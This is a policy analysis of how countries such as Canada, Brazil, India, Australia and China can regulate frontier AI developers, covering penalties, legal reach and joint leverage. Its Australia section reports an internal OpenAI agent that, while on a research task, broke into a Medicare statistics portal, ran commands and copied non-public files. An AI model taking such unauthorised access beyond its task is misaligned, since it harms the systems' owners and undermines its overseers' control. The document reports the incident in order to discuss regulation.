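Canada had no law on frontier models when the Tumbler Ridge shooting happened in February 2026. A bill that would have allowed fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue had lapsed a year earlier. No rule required OpenAI to tell the police about the account it had closed, and the federal privacy commissioner could investigate a company but not fine it.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa within two weeks of the shooting and afterwards complained that they had offered nothing substantial. Two days later, the company wrote to him promising a lower threshold for calling the police, a direct contact for Canadian officers and better detection of banned users who return. It also said that it would have reported the shooter's account under the new policy. The letter came about two months before the first suits in California.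 A company facing a grieving country will make substantial promises even without a statute, though the effect may not last once news coverage fades.

In July 2024 Brazil's data-protection regulator ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts or pay 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. Meta complied and switched off its generative AI tools in the country, then resumed training after agreeing to give users more notice and an easier way to object. The maximum fine under the data-protection law is 2 per cent of a company's Brazilian revenue, up to 50 million reais per violation. A broader AI bill passed the Senate in December 2024 but still needed approval from the lower house.

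India has mostly relied on its power to block websites and remove a platform's immunity for users' posts. In January 2026 the government gave X 72 hours to deal with Grok's images, and X blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts. In a March 2024 advisory, the government had told companies to get permission before releasing undertested AI models, but start-ups protested and it dropped the requirement within two weeks.

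### Australia and the Medicare breach

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was working on a harmless task, researching public spending on medicine. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It ran commands on the server without a password, copied non-public files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen any patient's records. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), ministers said the data were aggregate figures, which the government has since published.

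Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for tip-offs from the public |
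| 11 September | Staff at the agency that runs the portal read the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| By 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public |
| 6 October | OpenAI and Anthropic answer questions at a parliamentary inquiry |
| 10 November | The government announces a regulator |

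A duty to report breaches is worth much less without a duty to monitor. OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the report forward by 26 days, to 15 August, which was still eight weeks after the agent got in. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face break-in had prompted it to search old records of its agents' work. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the inquiry that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email.

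Albanese described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and complained directly to Sam Altman about the delay (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). Altman declined to appear before the inquiry and sent Kwon, who began with an apology.

#### What OpenAI promised

Kwon made several commitments that bear directly on catastrophic risk. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that OpenAI would tell affected organisations about breaches immediately, even with partial information, and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. The company had also added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if the model misuses the internet, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Few other changes reported after an outside complaint come as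 close to supplying what was missing in July.

By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to search its records, and had raised alignment's share of its computing power to a "low double-digit percentage" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026)).

Australia was responsible for only some of this. The search began because of Hugging Face, and OpenAI had announced a framework for faster reporting before Albanese made the Medicare breach public. The inquiry contributed by making a senior executive describe the changes in public, so politicians can hold him to them. A country of 28 million people may not be able to expect much more from a hearing, but this one took less than two weeks to arrange.

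#### What the government plans

The standards announced on 10 November would apply to every frontier developer that wants to operate in Australia. A developer would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- manage serious risks from its models
- allow independent evaluations
- report incidents quickly
- publish its safety and security framework
- keep up with the standards as they change

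Australia's AI Safety Institute would evaluate the models, and a new regulator could impose "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Reportable incidents would include "misaligned behaviour", according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). This could cover an agent's failed attempt to break into a server, which a developer might not have to report under the EU's rules.

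The plan covers more of the catastrophic-risk practices than any law now in force outside the EU, but the government does not expect to legislate until 2027 and has not said how large the penalties would be. It also accepted 18 recommendations from a separate review of the breach, but several are only for officials to "consider" a change. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no new duty to report incidents.

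#### Whether OpenAI broke Australian law

Australian computer-crime law can apply to someone overseas who interferes with a computer in Australia. Proving a guilty state of mind is harder, because OpenAI had asked its agent to do research, not to break in. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* discusses section 477.2 of the Criminal Code, which forbids unauthorised changes to data by someone who is at least reckless about impairing it. The agent's test file was a change but probably didn't impair anything. The government has not said whether it thinks OpenAI committed an offence.

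The review suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would be guilty if its model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Australia adopted a similar offence for foreign bribery in 2024, under which a company can defend itself by proving it had adequate procedures. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, wants to rule out the argument "that someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

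This offence might do more for containment than any other reform proposed in Australia. Prosecutors would not have to prove intent or the victim's financial loss, and using isolated test machines would be an obvious reasonable step for a developer to take. But the offence could discourage developers from admitting to breaches nobody else had noticed, unless prompt reporting counted in their favour.

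Existing criminal law has had little effect on developers so far. In July 2025 the campaign group PauseAI asked the federal police to investigate whether OpenAI had broken a law on biological weapons by releasing ChatGPT Agent, according to Information Age's *Is the new ChatGPT agent really a weapons risk*. No prosecution appears to have followed.

#### What Australia could withhold

Australia is a small market, but American developers want to build data centres there because it has land, energy and a stable government. In December 2025, OpenAI announced plans for a large one in Sydney. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that approvals for such projects came under more scrutiny after the breach. The parliamentary inquiry wants to make early access to new models for security agencies a condition of training in Australia.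 It also wants independent experts placed inside the leading companies.

A condition on training in Australia binds only a developer that needs to train there. If the Australian government asks for too much, the company can build in Texas or Abu Dhabi. The government also wants the investment, and presents its safety rules partly as a way to attract it, so a threat to refuse a data centre may not be very convincing.

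Australian courts have been cautious about controlling what American companies do elsewhere. In 2024 the country's online-safety commissioner ordered X to hide videos of a stabbing in a Sydney church. X blocked them in Australia, but a federal judge refused to keep in force an order to hide them worldwide, partly because a US court would probably not enforce it. An order to isolate a test machine in California would also apply outside Australia, so an Australian regulator would do better to make isolation a condition of operating in Australia than to ask a judge to order it.

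### China

China regulates chatbots more strictly than most countries, but its rules barely affect the leading American developers. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and many of those services need a security assessment and must register with the authorities. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models there and restrict access from China. Beijing already blocks ChatGPT, so it can't pressure OpenAI by threatening to block it.

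China's rules do affect American companies that want Chinese customers. Apple turned to Alibaba's models for its AI features on iPhones in China because it couldn't use ChatGPT there. This protected Apple's sales but didn't make ChatGPT safer. The rules also exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they would not cover an internal hacking test even if OpenAI did business in China.

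### Which powers cover training and internal use

Most of these laws regulate a product, how people use it or the data used to build it. A few would regulate the developer itself, including what it does before it has a product to sell.

| Country | Main power | Maximum penalty | Does it cover training or internal use? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | About $20,000 | Yes, for the largest models |
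| Japan | 2025 AI law | None | Only by request |
| United Kingdom | Online Safety Act | 10% of worldwide revenue | No |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute's agreements | None | If the developer agrees |
| Canada | Federal privacy law | No fine for most breaches | Only the use of personal data |
| Brazil | Data-protection law | 50 million reais per violation | Only the use of personal data |
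| India | Blocking and platform rules | Loss of access or immunity | No |
| Australia | Planned standards | Not yet announced | Yes, if parliament passes them as announced |
| China | Generative AI measures | Loss of access | No |

The laws with the strongest penalties have the least to do with catastrophic risk. Ofcom could fine a company billions of pounds over images but could not fine it over a badly isolated test. Korea's Act covers such a test, but the fine is trivial. Australia's plan could fill this gap because its duties would apply to any company operating in the country, even if the model that caused trouble was never for sale. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal, so a law limited to products would not have covered it.

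Even when a law covers internal use, compliance is hard to check from abroad. An Australian inspector has no right to enter a data centre in Texas, so the regulator would depend on the developer's records, evaluations that the developer agrees to host, and whistleblowers.

### Whether middle powers gain by acting together

A middle power is a country with some economic and diplomatic weight but much less than the United States or China. The more its demands would cost a developer, the more leverage it needs. Suppose Anthropic kept earning $17.0 billion a quarter, and that Australia supplied 2 per cent of this, the EU 20 per cent, and Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia together 15 per cent.

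| Who threatens to exclude the company | Revenue at stake each year |
| --- | --- |
| Australia | $1.4 billion |
| The five countries | $10.2 billion |
| The five countries and the EU | $23.8 billion |

Australia's threat would easily justify isolating a few test machines, which might cost $1 million a year, but not the 90-day delay that cost $5.4 billion in the earlier example. The five countries could justify that delay if the company thought they were more likely than not to carry out their threat. With the EU, a one in four chance would be enough. Joint action therefore matters most for expensive practices, particularly delaying a release, and hardly at all for cheap ones.

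The dispute over Grok's images is the closest thing to a test of whether foreign regulators can change what a US developer does. In January 2026 regulators in India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Britain, the EU and elsewhere acted within about two weeks of each other, without much coordination, and X restricted the image feature worldwide. But X gave up little by doing so, and California's attorney general was also investigating.

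Acting together would also save work. Ten countries could accept one evaluation of a model, which would suit developers and make better use of the few people able to evaluate models. Several governments' AI institutes, including those of Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia, already belong to an international network that runs joint testing exercises but sets no conditions for selling a model.

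The Manchester Compact would be broader, but the G20 works by consensus, so the United States and China, as members, could each weaken or block the text. A smaller group could go further by requiring the same incident reports and independent checks in each member's law. Countries would be strongly tempted to stay out, because they could then offer to host developers' data centres.

Some middle powers control supplies that AI developers need even more than they need customers. South Korean companies make most of the memory used in AI chips, and Japanese companies supply nearly all the light-sensitive chemicals for the most advanced chipmaking. Amadori and colleagues proposed in 2025 that middle powers use trade restrictions to build an international agreement against superintelligence. Cutting off these supplies would certainly get the US government's attention, but it would also badly hurt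 the countries' own biggest exporters and invite retaliation from the US, an ally that several of them depend on for defence. It is therefore hard to imagine outside an emergency.

### Whether Washington can override them

Trade threats have worked on some of these governments. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations hurt American technology companies. In November South Korea promised in a joint trade statement that its rules on digital services would not discriminate against American firms.

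In 2025 Trump imposed a 50 per cent tariff on many Brazilian goods, partly over a Brazilian court's orders against American social media companies. The court did not back down, and within months Trump exempted coffee and beef, which Americans wanted to buy. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law he had used for that tariff did not authorise tariffs. The president can still use other trade laws, but these generally require more procedure or set tighter limits.

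Washington can also withhold the models. Australia gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in early June 2026, when Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in 15 countries. About a week later, the Commerce Department's export-control order cut foreigners off from two newer Anthropic models for 18 days. A government that relies on American AI to find vulnerabilities in its networks has to consider whether fining an American developer could lead to losing that help. Britain's institute likewise can't test a model that Washington won't let it access.

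A developer that cuts off a country also loses its customers there and gives them a reason to switch to Chinese models, many of which anyone can download. Developers can therefore more credibly threaten to withdraw for a few weeks, or to withhold one especially dangerous model, than to leave permanently in response to regulation.

The US government is most likely to intervene when a developer asks for help. A tax or an order to withdraw a popular model would give a developer a strong reason to ask. Mandatory incident reporting probably would not lead developers to ask, because OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome it.
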